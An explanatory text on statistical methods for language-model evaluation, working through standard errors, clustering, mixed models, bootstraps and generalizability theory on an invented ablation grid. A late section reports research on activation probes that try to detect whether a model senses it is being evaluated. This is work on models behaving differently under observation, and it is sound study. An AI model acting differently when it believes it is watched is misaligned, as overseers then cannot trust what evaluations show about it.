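Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single response, from the unit of analysis, which is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. In a comparison of several models, Lin treats the model as the unit of analysis. If a researcher runs each model 20 times and averages the runs, the sample size is the number of models.

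The choice between 1.41 and 3.87 depends on the claim and can't be made from the grid alone. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) show this with a simulation in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They created a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They then drew 1% of the units at random, estimated the effect, and repeated this 10,000 times. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals were much too wide, containing the true effect every time.

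If the population had instead consisted of 1,000 clusters, and the researcher had first drawn 100 of them, the clustered standard error would have been right and the ordinary one far too small. The sample could look the same in both cases. Abadie and colleagues conclude that the two standard errors are correct for different estimands, and that the researcher has to choose between them using knowledge of how the sample was drawn. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives the same rule for randomised experiments on clustered samples. Researchers should ignore the clustering when estimating the average effect for the sampled units, and adjust for it when estimating the effect for a population that includes unsampled clusters.

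In the grid, the models are the clusters. Models A to D are the whole population if the question is only about them, but a sample of four if it is about language models in general.

### Treating the cells as 20 observations

The pooled standard error ignores both the rows and the columns. The squared deviations of the 20 cells from 11 add up to 1,076. Of this, 900 comes from differences between the model means and 176 from differences between tasks within each model. Dividing by 19 gives a variance of 56.6 and a standard deviation of 7.53, so

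$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{7.53}{\sqrt{20}} = 1.68$$

The multiplier for 20 values is 2.09, and the interval is 11 ± 3.5.

The interval of ±3.5 is too narrow by a factor of 2.3 for a claim about models in general. If the true standard error is 3.87, it contains the population mean only about 64% of the time. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called this mistake "sacrificial pseudoreplication", a term that *GYROval* applies to language model evaluation. The researcher has several independent units but sacrifices the information about how much they differ by pooling all their measurements.

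The design effect leads to the same conclusion. The estimated correlation between two cells from the same model is 0.84, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.84, or about 4.4, so the 20 cells are equivalent to fewer than five independent observations.

For a claim about these four models on new tasks, the pooled standard error is too large (1.68 instead of 1.41), because most of it comes from differences between models that would be the same in every repetition. The pooled 95% interval is still slightly too narrow (±3.5 instead of ±3.9), because it uses the multiplier for 20 observations when there are only five tasks. These two mistakes happen to nearly cancel here. If model A lost 10 points more on every task and model D lost 10 points fewer, the correct standard error would still be 1.41, but the pooled one would rise to 3.19.

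For a claim about exactly these models and tasks, the pooled standard error is more than seven times too large.

Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, give an example in which pooling hides a real difference and produces a spurious correlation in the same data. They simulated four subjects with 20 measurements under each of two conditions. The true means of the conditions differed by 2 in every subject, while the subjects' baselines varied with a standard deviation of 15. A t-test found the difference between conditions in each subject separately (p ≤ 0.02) but missed it in the pooled data (p = 0.29). The pooled data also showed a correlation of 0.98 between the two conditions, which came entirely from the baselines, since no subject had a correlation beyond ±0.14.

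*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* describes two errors that can come from ignoring clusters in experiments that apply every condition within every cluster. If the effect varies between clusters, ignoring them produces too many false positives, even when the variation is small. If only the baseline varies, ignoring them can hide a real effect. Each cell in the invented grid is a difference between two ablations, which removes much of the variation in baseline accuracy. But the effect of the ablation varies a lot between models, so false positives are the main danger for a general claim.

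### Averaging the errors instead of the results

The phrase "averaged within models" can be misleading. It may mean that the researcher reduced each model to its mean and calculated the standard error from the spread of those means, which gives 3.87. But some researchers calculate a standard error for each model from its tasks and then average these standard errors:

$$\frac{1.61 + 1.34 + 1.61 + 1.34}{4} = 1.48$$

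The 1.48 describes how precisely the researcher typically knows one model's mean over tasks of this kind. It isn't the standard error of the grand mean. It would be the same if the four model means were all 11 or if they ranged from −50 to 70. It wouldn't systematically shrink if the researcher tested 40 models instead of four, even if each model had its own tasks.

A researcher who notices that an average of four estimates should be more precise than a single one might combine the errors in the usual way, by adding their squares:

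$$\frac{\sqrt{1.61^2 + 1.34^2 + 1.61^2 + 1.34^2}}{4} = 0.74$$

Dowding and Haufe give this formula for an equally weighted average over subjects. It is correct when the subjects' errors are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for people in a brain-imaging study because each person's recording has its own noise. Models tested on the same tasks share some of their error, so the formula is wrong for them. If the researcher happened to choose tasks on which the heads matter unusually much, all four model means are too high, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

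The correct formula includes a covariance for each pair of models. Longjohn and colleagues write it out for an average over tasks, and it works the same way for an average over models:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{grand mean}) = \frac{1}{4^2}\Bigl[\sum_{m}\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_m) + 2\sum_{\text{pairs}}\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{y}_m,\bar{y}_{m'})\Bigr]$$

Here $\bar{y}_m$ is the mean of model m. Its variance is the variance of the model's five cells divided by 5, and the covariance of two model means is the covariance of their cells divided by 5. The cell variances for the four models are 13, 9, 13 and 9, for a total of 44. The covariance is 13 for models A and C and 9 for each of the other five pairs, for a total of 58. The grand mean therefore has a variance of (44 + 2 × 58)/(16 × 5) = 2 and a standard error of √2, or 1.41, as before. Leaving out the covariances gives a variance of 44/80 = 0.55 and a standard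 error of 0.74. Longjohn and colleagues point out that when the correlations are positive, a variance calculated as if they were zero is only a lower bound.

The standard error of an average also can't exceed the average of the standard errors, and it reaches that value only if all the errors rise and fall together. For the four fixed models, this maximum is 1.48. The correct value of 1.41 is close to it because the models' losses follow nearly the same pattern across tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 1. In this grid, testing four models instead of one hardly reduced the uncertainty about new tasks.

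The word "pooled" is also confusing. EleutherAI's *Releases*, the change log of a widely used benchmarking tool, mentions a switch from "combined" to "pooled" variance for the standard error of a group of tasks. In statistics, a pooled variance is usually an average of the variances within groups, which leaves out the differences between groups. With models as the groups, the invented grid has a pooled variance of 176/16 = 11 and a standard error of √(11/20), which is again 0.74. Many people also use "pooling" to mean treating all 20 cells as one sample, which gives a standard error of 1.68.

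### The case for averaging down to independent units

An interpretability team faced a similar choice when it studied chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The team measured how strongly each sentence influences later ones in two ways, one based on changes in the model's predictions and the other on the written text. Each of 20 responses therefore produced two matrices of equal size, with 1,000 to 40,000 entries per matrix. The team expected the two matrices to be correlated.

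The team calculated one correlation for each of the 20 responses, then reported the average and that 18 of them were positive. Pooling all the entries into one dataset would have given a single correlation based on more than 100,000 points, with a tiny p-value.

One of the researchers explained the decision with a hypothetical case in which the correlation was positive in 11 responses and negative in 9. That split should convince nobody, because a fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven 82% of the time. But if every response had 10,000 entries, pooling them would be like counting 110,000 points in favour of the hypothesis and 90,000 against it. If the points were independent, that result would be about 45 standard errors from an even split.

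The actual result of 18 out of 20 remains strong after averaging. Twenty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 4 times in 10,000. A modest number of independent units is enough to establish an effect that is consistent across them.

Averaging also avoids the kind of spurious correlation that Dowding and Haufe produced. If some responses have high values in both matrices and others have low values in both, the pooled entries will be correlated even if they are unrelated within every response. Finally, the researcher argued that a multilevel regression, which models all the entries and the responses together, would have been more technically correct, but that many machine learning readers don't know the method, while they can understand an average and a count immediately.

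One drawback is that a response with 1,000 entries counts as much as one with 40,000, even though the smaller response's correlation is less precise. This matters little if the true correlation varies a lot between responses, because more entries per response do not reduce that variation.

The independent unit depends on the claim. The 20 responses can support a claim about responses from the model that wrote them, but to make a claim about models in general, the researcher would have to average once more, to get one number per model.

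### Does averaging throw data away?

Reducing 20 cells to four model means looks wasteful, and it seems to ignore how uncertain each mean is. To see why it doesn't, write the result for model m on task t as

$$y_{mt} = \mu + a_m + b_t + c_{mt}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_m$ is how much model m differs from it, $b_t$ is the effect of task t on all models, and $c_{mt}$ is everything specific to that model on that task, including noise from items. Averaging over the five tasks gives

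$$\bar{y}_m = \mu + a_m + \bar{b} + \bar{c}_m$$

All the models share $\bar{b}$, so it doesn't contribute to the spread of the means. If $a_m$ has variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the $c_{mt}$ are independent with variance $\sigma_c^2$, the model means have variance $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2/5$. Dividing by the number of models gives

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{models}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{20}$$

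This is the variance of the grand mean if the researcher repeated the study with new models on the same tasks. It already includes the variance of the cell-specific noise, divided by the number of cells (20), so the researcher shouldn't add the within-model standard errors. It doesn't include the shared term $\bar{b}$ because the tasks stay the same. A claim about both new models and new tasks needs an additional term for $\bar{b}$.

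*Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) compares two ways to analyse repeated measurements. Neuroscientists often take, say, ten recordings from each of 12 mice, half of them genetically modified. They can average the recordings for each mouse and run a t-test on the 12 averages, or they can fit a multilevel model to all 120 recordings. On simulated data of this shape, both methods gave the same result (t = 2.68, p = 0.023). The two methods are mathematically equivalent when every cluster (here, each mouse) has the same number of measurements.

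Aarts and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging could reduce a study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, by 40%. McNabb and Murayama traced the apparent loss to the test that Aarts and colleagues had used with the multilevel model. That test relied on a large-sample approximation and gave too many false positives when there were few clusters, so it also detected more real effects. The 40% was also a relative reduction, so a drop in power from 8% to 7% would count as a 12.5% loss.

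McNabb and Murayama also found that the multilevel software often had trouble fitting models to small samples. When measurements within a cluster were only weakly correlated, over 20% of the fits were singular, which typically means the software estimated some source of variation as zero. Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data*, reply that this problem arises with maximum-likelihood methods and that Bayesian multilevel models largely avoid it. They agree that averaging doesn't automatically reduce power.

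Dowding and Haufe object that a t-test on plain averages gives every subject the same weight and ignores what the researcher knows about each subject's precision. They recommend weighting each subject by one over the total variance, which helps when some subjects have much noisier data than others. They also warn that a common estimate of the variance between subjects is unreliable when there are few subjects, and can make p-values too small. In a complete grid with similar numbers of items, the model means are about equally precise, so weighting adds little, and with only four models there is a real risk of getting the weights wrong.

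Averaging loses information that matters for other questions. The four means alone are not enough to see that every model's smallest loss was on task 5, sometimes in a tie, to tell how much of the variation comes from tasks, or to calculate the standard error for new tasks. McNabb and Murayama note that averages can't handle crossed random factors, so their result applies to the grid only when the tasks are treated as fixed.

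### When models have different tasks

The argument above requires every model to have the same tasks, because otherwise $\bar{b}$ differs between models. Suppose the prompts for tasks 4 and 5 are too long for models C and D, which leaves four empty cells. Model C's mean over the other three tasks is 10 instead of 8, and model D's is 4 instead of 2. The grand mean rises from 11 to 12, and the across-model standard error falls from 3.87 to 3.37. C and D look more like A and B only because their means leave out the two tasks with the smallest losses.

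The simplest fix is to use only the tasks that all the models completed. On tasks 1 to 3, the model means are 22, 16, 10 and 4. Their spread is the same as in the full grid, so the standard error is again 3.87. The grand mean is now 13, however, and the claim covers three tasks instead of five.

The researcher can also estimate the missing cells by assuming that each result is the sum of a model effect and a task effect. On the shared tasks, model C's losses average 9 points below the mean of A and B, and model D's average 15 points below. On task 4, A and B average 15, so the estimates are 6 for C and 0 for D. On task 5 they are 4 and −2. The model means are then 20, 14, 8 and 2, exactly as in the full grid. Estimates from real data will rarely be this accurate, and the method fails if the heads matter differently in C and D on long prompts. The researcher also shouldn't count the estimated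 cells as new observations when calculating the error.

Gaps in the grid cause the same problem in psychology, where researchers used to average once over participants and once over words. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* gives an example with 1,020 participants and 420 words, in which people responded faster to a word if they had just seen a related one. The advantage was 14.9 milliseconds when averaged by participant and 16.2 when averaged by word. The two figures differ because errors and outliers had left gaps. In a complete grid the two averages agree, as they do in the invented one, where both are 11.

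A grid can look complete and still have this problem if the tasks have different weights in different models. Interpretability researchers often keep only the items that the intact model gets right, so the number of items per task differs between models. EleutherAI's *groups and benchmarks*, a guide to its benchmarking tool, explains that the tool weights MMLU subjects by size. If a researcher weighted tasks by size after this filtering, a weak model's mean would mostly reflect easy tasks, while a strong model's would be more balanced. Giving each task equal weight prevents this, although the filtered items within a task may still differ between models.

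Even after a correction for missing tasks, a model with fewer tasks has a less precise mean. The difference is small in the invented grid, where $\sigma_c^2$ is about 1.3 and $\sigma_a^2$ is about 60. The total variance is about 60 for a model with five tasks and 61 for a model with one, so the best weights are almost equal. Weighting by the number of tasks would instead give the first model five times the weight of the second, and the grand mean would mostly describe the models with the most complete results.

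## Can more tasks make up for having few models?

The broadest claim about the invented grid is that language models in general lose about 11 points on tasks of this kind. Another researcher checking it would draw four new models and five new tasks, so the standard error has to include the variation from both. Adding tasks reduces only a small part of it. Going from five tasks to fifty would lower the standard error from 4.12 to 3.89, while adding a fifth model instead would lower it to 3.73.

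### Splitting the variance three ways

The result for model m on task t is again $y_{mt} = \mu + a_m + b_t + c_{mt}$, with a model effect, a task effect and a remainder specific to the cell. The task effects now change from one repetition to the next, as the model effects do. The grand mean contains an average of M model effects, an average of T task effects and an average of MT remainders. If all of these are independent, their variances add up:

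$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{grand mean}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{MT}$$

Statisticians call $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ variance components, because each is the part of the total variance due to one source. The oldest way to estimate them is a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the squared deviations in the grid among the sources.

Differences between the model means again account for 900 of the total of 1,076. The other 176 now splits into 160 for tasks and a remainder of 16. The task figure is 160 because the squared deviations of the five task averages add up to 40, and each average covers four cells. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square.

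| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What the mean square estimates | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 900 | 3 | 300 | $5\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2$ | 59.7 |
| Tasks | 160 | 4 | 40 | $4\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2$ | 9.7 |
| Remainder | 16 | 12 | 1.3 | $\sigma_c^2$ | 1.3 |

The last column follows by subtraction. For models it is (300 − 1.3)/5, and for tasks it is (40 − 1.3)/4. The standard error of the grand mean is then

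$$\sqrt{\frac{59.7}{4} + \frac{9.7}{5} + \frac{1.3}{20}} = \sqrt{14.93 + 1.93 + 0.07} = 4.12$$

With the multiplier for four values, 3.18, the 95% interval is 11 ± 13.1. Satterthwaite's approximation, which combines the degrees of freedom of the three mean squares, gives ±11.7. This interval is narrower than the ±12.3 for new models on the same tasks, even though its standard error is larger. The discrepancy illustrates how rough any such interval is with four models.

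The remainder of 1.3 includes both item noise and the interaction between model and task, meaning that the heads matter unusually much to a particular model on a particular task. Item noise would account for 1.0 of it if every cell had an independent standard error of 1 point. Separating the two requires repeated measurements within each cell. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses paraphrases as the repeats in a grid of facts and tasks. If a model kept each fact in one store that served every task, the log-probability of a correct answer should be a fact term plus a task term. The interaction between fact and task was significant at every training checkpoint, so the data didn't support a single store.

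### What a larger grid would achieve

If the variance components stay the same, the formula predicts the standard error for any other grid.

| Models | Tasks | Cells | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 3.89 |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 3.30 |

Extra tasks cannot reduce the first term, 59.7/4, so the standard error with four models cannot fall below 3.86. Doubling the number of models to eight requires 40 cells and lowers the standard error to 3.07, provided the new models are as independent of one another as the first four. Even with the original 20 cells, ten models on two tasks would give a lower standard error than four models on five tasks, although two tasks would provide little information about how much tasks vary.

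Adding tasks is still the right choice if the claim is only about these four models on new tasks. Using 50 tasks instead of five would lower the standard error from 1.41 to 0.45.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of the same tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyses a simulated agent with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and an average success rate of 0.48. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct one is 0.073, about three times as large. More attempts per task would keep shrinking the incorrect standard error, but the correct one would still include the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

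These projections depend on the estimate of 59.7 for the variance between models, which comes from only four means. If the model effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for that variance runs from about 19 to about 830. The researcher can be confident that models differ much more than item noise would explain, but can't use this grid to plan a study to a precise target.

Real studies have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably a set of safety tests ranks a handful of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.88). Leaving out one benchmark raised it to 0.58, and using the data from before exclusions lowered it to 0.00. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) was a much larger study that decomposed 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. Its interval for the variance between systems was still wider than ±100%, although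 it estimated the smallest detectable difference between two systems to within about ±7%. The error variance had tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, while the variance between systems had 41.

### Mixed-effects models

The analysis of variance is straightforward only for a complete grid. A mixed-effects model uses the same equation but estimates the variance components by maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that would make the observed results most probable. The usual variant, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), also accounts for the overall mean being an estimate.

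In the R package lme4, the formula for the invented grid is

`loss ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | task)`

The first `1` is the overall mean. The term `(1 | model)` gives each model its own deviation from that mean, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance the software estimates, and `(1 | task)` does the same for tasks. These random effects are crossed because each model's deviation applies to all the tasks and each task's deviation applies to all the models. For a complete grid with clearly positive variance components, REML gives the same components as the table (59.7, 9.7 and 1.3) and the same standard error (4.12). REML also works when cells are missing, and the researcher can add explanatory variables such as model size.

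*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this method in an interpretability experiment. Each result comes from one combination of language model, training language and evaluation language, and all three have crossed random effects. The fixed effects include the typological distance between the two languages, model size, and the interaction between distance and size.

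If the researcher enters raw accuracies instead of losses, the formula needs a random slope. Suppose each model and task has one row for random heads and one for the chosen heads, distinguished by a variable `ablation`. The term `(1 | model)` lets models differ in overall accuracy but assumes that they all lose the same amount, so the standard error of the loss leaves out the main source of uncertainty. A random slope, `(1 + ablation | model)`, lets the loss vary between models. Lin recommends adding random slopes when they may be warranted, unless the software then fails to converge. *Causal Interventions* began with the fullest set of slopes and removed them until the software converged, which left no random slopes. If the effect of typological distance differs between models, the paper's significance tests are probably too optimistic.

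*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that an incomplete formula can also make standard errors too large. The study compared six open language models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. Its first mixed model had a random effect for subject only and gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two language models, close to the value for models tested on separate questions. Adding a random effect for each question within its subject lowered the standard error to 1.30 points, because the mixed model then accounted for all six language models having answered the same questions.

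An analysis of variance on the same data showed the same gain. The ratio of the variance between models to the remaining variance was 4.45 (p = 0.0005) when the analysis allowed for differences between questions and 2.90 (p = 0.013) when it ignored them. Mandujano Reyes treats the six models as fixed, so these results apply only to differences among those six.

With few models, a mixed model is also prone to singular fits, in which the software estimates a variance component as exactly zero. This happened in a simulation by Mandujano Reyes with weakly clustered right-or-wrong answers, where the fitted model reduced to an ordinary one without clustering, with no indication of the change. An estimate of zero variance between four models is suspect, since it may only mean that the four happened to be similar.

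Small samples don't rule the method out, though. Benito-Santos and colleagues applied it to monolingual and multilingual language models that detect hate speech in two languages, and report finding systematic differences between the languages even with few models.

### Resampling models and tasks

Bootstrapping the cells gives about the same standard error as the pooled formula, although it seems to avoid the need to choose a formula. The researcher draws 20 cells at random from the grid, with replacement, calculates their mean, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the standard deviation of the means. For the invented grid this gives 1.64, compared with a pooled standard error of 1.68, and is far below 4.12.

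Resampling single cells fails for the same reason as the pooled standard error. A resample nearly always contains results from all four models in roughly equal numbers, so it almost never resembles a study that drew four models like A. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) shows that this method captures the remainder correctly but understates the variance due to rows by a factor of roughly the number of cells in a row. For the invented grid, the contribution of the models comes out as 2.2 instead of 14.9.

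The error can be much larger. In Owen's example, a Netflix data set with over 100 million ratings, a typical rating shares its film with about 56,000 others. Resampling individual ratings would understate the variance due to films by about that factor. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), giving each observation an independent random weight instead of resampling has almost the same problem.

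Owen's alternative is to resample the rows and columns separately. For the invented grid, the researcher would

1. draw four models with replacement, for example A, A, C and D;
2. draw five tasks with replacement, for example 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5;
3. take every combination of the two draws, so that model A's result on task 3 appears 2 × 3 = 6 times;
4. calculate the mean, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

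This gives a standard error of 3.59, which is far better than 1.64 but still below 4.12. In large grids the method slightly overestimates the standard error, because it counts the remainder about three times. In a small grid, a larger error makes the estimate too low. The resamples are based on the spread of the four observed models around their own mean, which amounts to dividing by 4 where the analysis of variance divides by 3. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed random effects, even in a complete grid.

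Sälevä and colleagues used resampling to measure how much the choice of tasks matters. They reanalysed six versions of models that find names in text, tested on 61 datasets in 51 languages. When they held the datasets fixed, the standard errors of the overall scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points. When they also resampled the datasets, every standard error was at least 0.5 points, and many were much larger.

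Sälevä and colleagues also compared the six models in pairs. With the datasets held fixed, 13 of the 15 differences were more than two standard errors from zero. In a second simulation, which drew 10 of the 61 datasets each time, 8 of the 15 were. Comparing the two counts exaggerates the effect of treating datasets as random, because a mean over 10 datasets is less than half as precise as one over 61. But the second count fairly reflects what someone with only ten datasets could conclude. The models weren't resampled, so the standard errors apply only to these six.

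### Partial pooling

A Bayesian hierarchical model uses the same equation and adds a prior distribution for each variance component. It returns a range of plausible values for every quantity, so the uncertainty about $\sigma_a^2$ carries over into the interval for the grand mean. The analysis of variance, by contrast, inserts 59.7 into the formula as though it were known.

The model also estimates each group by partial pooling, which *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes as a compromise between analysing all groups as one and analysing each alone. Consider model A's loss of 25 points on task 1. The earlier estimates for model A were a mean of 20, a variance of 10.1 between tasks and item noise of 2.9 with 1,000 items. If one takes these as known, the best estimate of the true loss on task 1 is

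$$20 + \frac{10.1}{10.1 + 2.9}\,(25 - 20) = 23.9$$

With 100 items, the noise would be 29 and the estimate would be 21.3. The noisier a cell is, the further the estimate moves toward the mean, because a very high result from a small sample is more likely to be partly luck.

Longjohn and colleagues applied both a hierarchical model and their bootstrap to the image benchmark VTAB. For the top model, the hierarchical method gave an interval of 67.7% to 68.2%, almost the same as the bootstrap's 67.8% to 68.1%. Each task had at least 711 test images, so partial pooling could improve little.

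The bootstrap and the hierarchical model disagreed in a constructed example. Models A and B both had a true accuracy of 50% on three tasks, except that B had 52.5% on the first, which had only 200 questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference included zero, while the hierarchical model correctly found B better. However, the priors had means of 52.5% for B and 50% for A, each with the weight of 4,000 questions. Even if the two models had scored the same on every task, the hierarchical model would have estimated B's lead at 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 in the example. The example shows how strongly a prior can influence the result, but it is weak evidence that hierarchical models detect real differences better.

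A prior is hard to avoid when there are few models, because the data alone allow absurdly large values for the variance between models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, chose Bayesian estimation for this reason. They analysed agent leaderboards, which lack most combinations of model, task and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions). They caution that a prior can produce an estimate even where the data contain no information. For example, if one group of models had been tested only on tasks 1 to 3 and another only on tasks 4 and 5, the results could not separate a difference between the groups from a difference between the tasks. With four models, the researcher should therefore report how much the interval changes under a wider and a narrower prior.

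### When simple averages are enough

Interpretability researcher Bogdan averaged within each of 20 responses, partly because few readers know multilevel regression. Bogdan's general rule in *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* is to prefer a simple analysis to a complex one, but a complex one to a wrong one. If a complicated analysis matters, it can go in an appendix.

For a complete grid, keeping the analysis simple has little downside. A reader can calculate the standard error of 4.12 by hand from only the three mean squares, as the square root of (300 + 40 − 1.3)/20 = 16.93. The across-model standard error, which needs only the four model means, is 3.87, just 6% smaller. The two are close because there are few models and they vary much more than the tasks do.

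That changes when there are many models and few tasks. With 20 models, five tasks and the same variance components, the across-model standard error would be 1.73, while the correct one for new models and new tasks would be 2.22. The across-model figure is too small because task effects shift all the model means equally, so averaging within models hides the uncertainty from having only five tasks.

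An average can mislead more when the interaction is large, because it then describes few of the cells. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to the scores of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance, so a model's average is a fairly good guide to its result on any one benchmark. On reasoning tests, the interaction between benchmark and model accounted for 46.3% of the variance, more than differences between models did. A model's average over the reasoning benchmarks therefore depends heavily on which ones are included, and Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend reporting each benchmark separately.

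In the invented grid, the interaction accounts for at most 1.3 of the total variance of 70.7. A researcher can see that it is small without fitting anything, because the models' losses rise and fall together across tasks. If the models in a real grid change rank from task to task, a mean with an error bar is a poor summary, however the researcher calculates the bar.

### A probe score that depends on the prompt

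Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an interaction of this kind in an interpretability method. Several groups have tried to determine from a model's activations whether it detects that it is being tested. They average the activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average over prompts that suggest ordinary use, and use the difference as a direction. The score measures how well this direction separates held-out examples of the two kinds. It is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, taken at the layer where that distance is largest. The AUROC is the chance that a random example of one kind lies further along the direction than a random example of the other. Two earlier studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, found opposite trends in how this score changes with model size.

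The method doesn't specify the wording of the prompts. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest deployment, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each. Noël tested all 36 pairs on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table below gives the scores for three pairs that all use a monitored trial as the evaluation framing and differ only in the deployment framing.

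| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs, 21 had positive correlations and 15 had negative ones, and both published results lie within the range of these correlations. Although a correlation over four points could easily be noise, the wording has a stable influence on the apparent effect of model size. When Noël calculated each pair's trend separately on two halves of the scoring items, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.78.

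To analyse this, Noël used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It starts from the variance components but asks how reliably a measurement ranks the things it measures. These are the objects of measurement, typically pupils in an exam and here the language models. The conditions that a researcher might have chosen differently, such as the framing and the items, are called facets. With k framings and n samples of items, the generalizability coefficient is

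$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mw}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are the variances from the interactions of model with framing and model with items, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 means that a new set of framings and items would rank the models the same way, and 0 means that the ranking is arbitrary. The formula leaves out the general effect of a framing, because a framing that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. That effect does change the level of a score, so the theory has a second, stricter coefficient for score levels.

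Variance between models was the main source of error in the grand mean, but in this formula it is the signal, because the aim is to rank models. The coefficient for the invented grid is 59.7/(59.7 + 1.3/5), or 0.996. The grid's five tasks therefore rank its four models almost perfectly, although four models give only a rough estimate of the average over all models.

At the other extreme, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score in Noël's grid. With one framing and one sample of items, as in the published studies, the coefficient was 0.018. The framing-by-model component was 13.4 times the item-by-model component, so adding framings would raise the coefficient far more than adding items. Unlimited items with one framing would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the study's own sample of items would raise it to 0.541.

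The coefficient for Noël's full design was 0.257, below the usual standard of 0.80 for a reliable measurement. Treating the design's 36 pairs of framings and items as unrelated prompts, instead of a six-by-six crossing, would have overstated the coefficient by a factor of more than two. With the variances Noël measured, no number of framings would raise it to 0.80 without more items as well. About nine framings would be enough if the models differed as much as their published scores do, but those scores have a spread of 0.102, and the models' spread was only 0.023 after averaging over all 36 pairs.

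Noël also checked the score itself by writing 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description but differ in details such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. Adding items or prompts can't average this out in a study that uses only one version. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* makes the same point about any fixed choice, whose contribution shrinks only when researchers combine results from different designs.

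Noël also built directions after shuffling the evaluation and deployment labels, so that the labels carried no information about either. These directions still reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. Even a perfectly reliable score could therefore be measuring something other than a sense of being tested. It may well be measuring the form of the text, since a classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds of scoring example with an AUROC of 0.993.

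Other studies have found ceilings like the 0.021 for unlimited items. On the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues analysed, infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, because each model had run with only a few scaffolds. With the total number of tasks fixed, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Anand studied the scores that language models give as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77, and a single judge couldn't reach a reliability of 0.80 with any number of items. But when the judges compared two answers side by side instead of grading each alone, the ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986. A low ceiling can therefore result from the procedure, and improving the procedure then raises it more easily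 than adding data.

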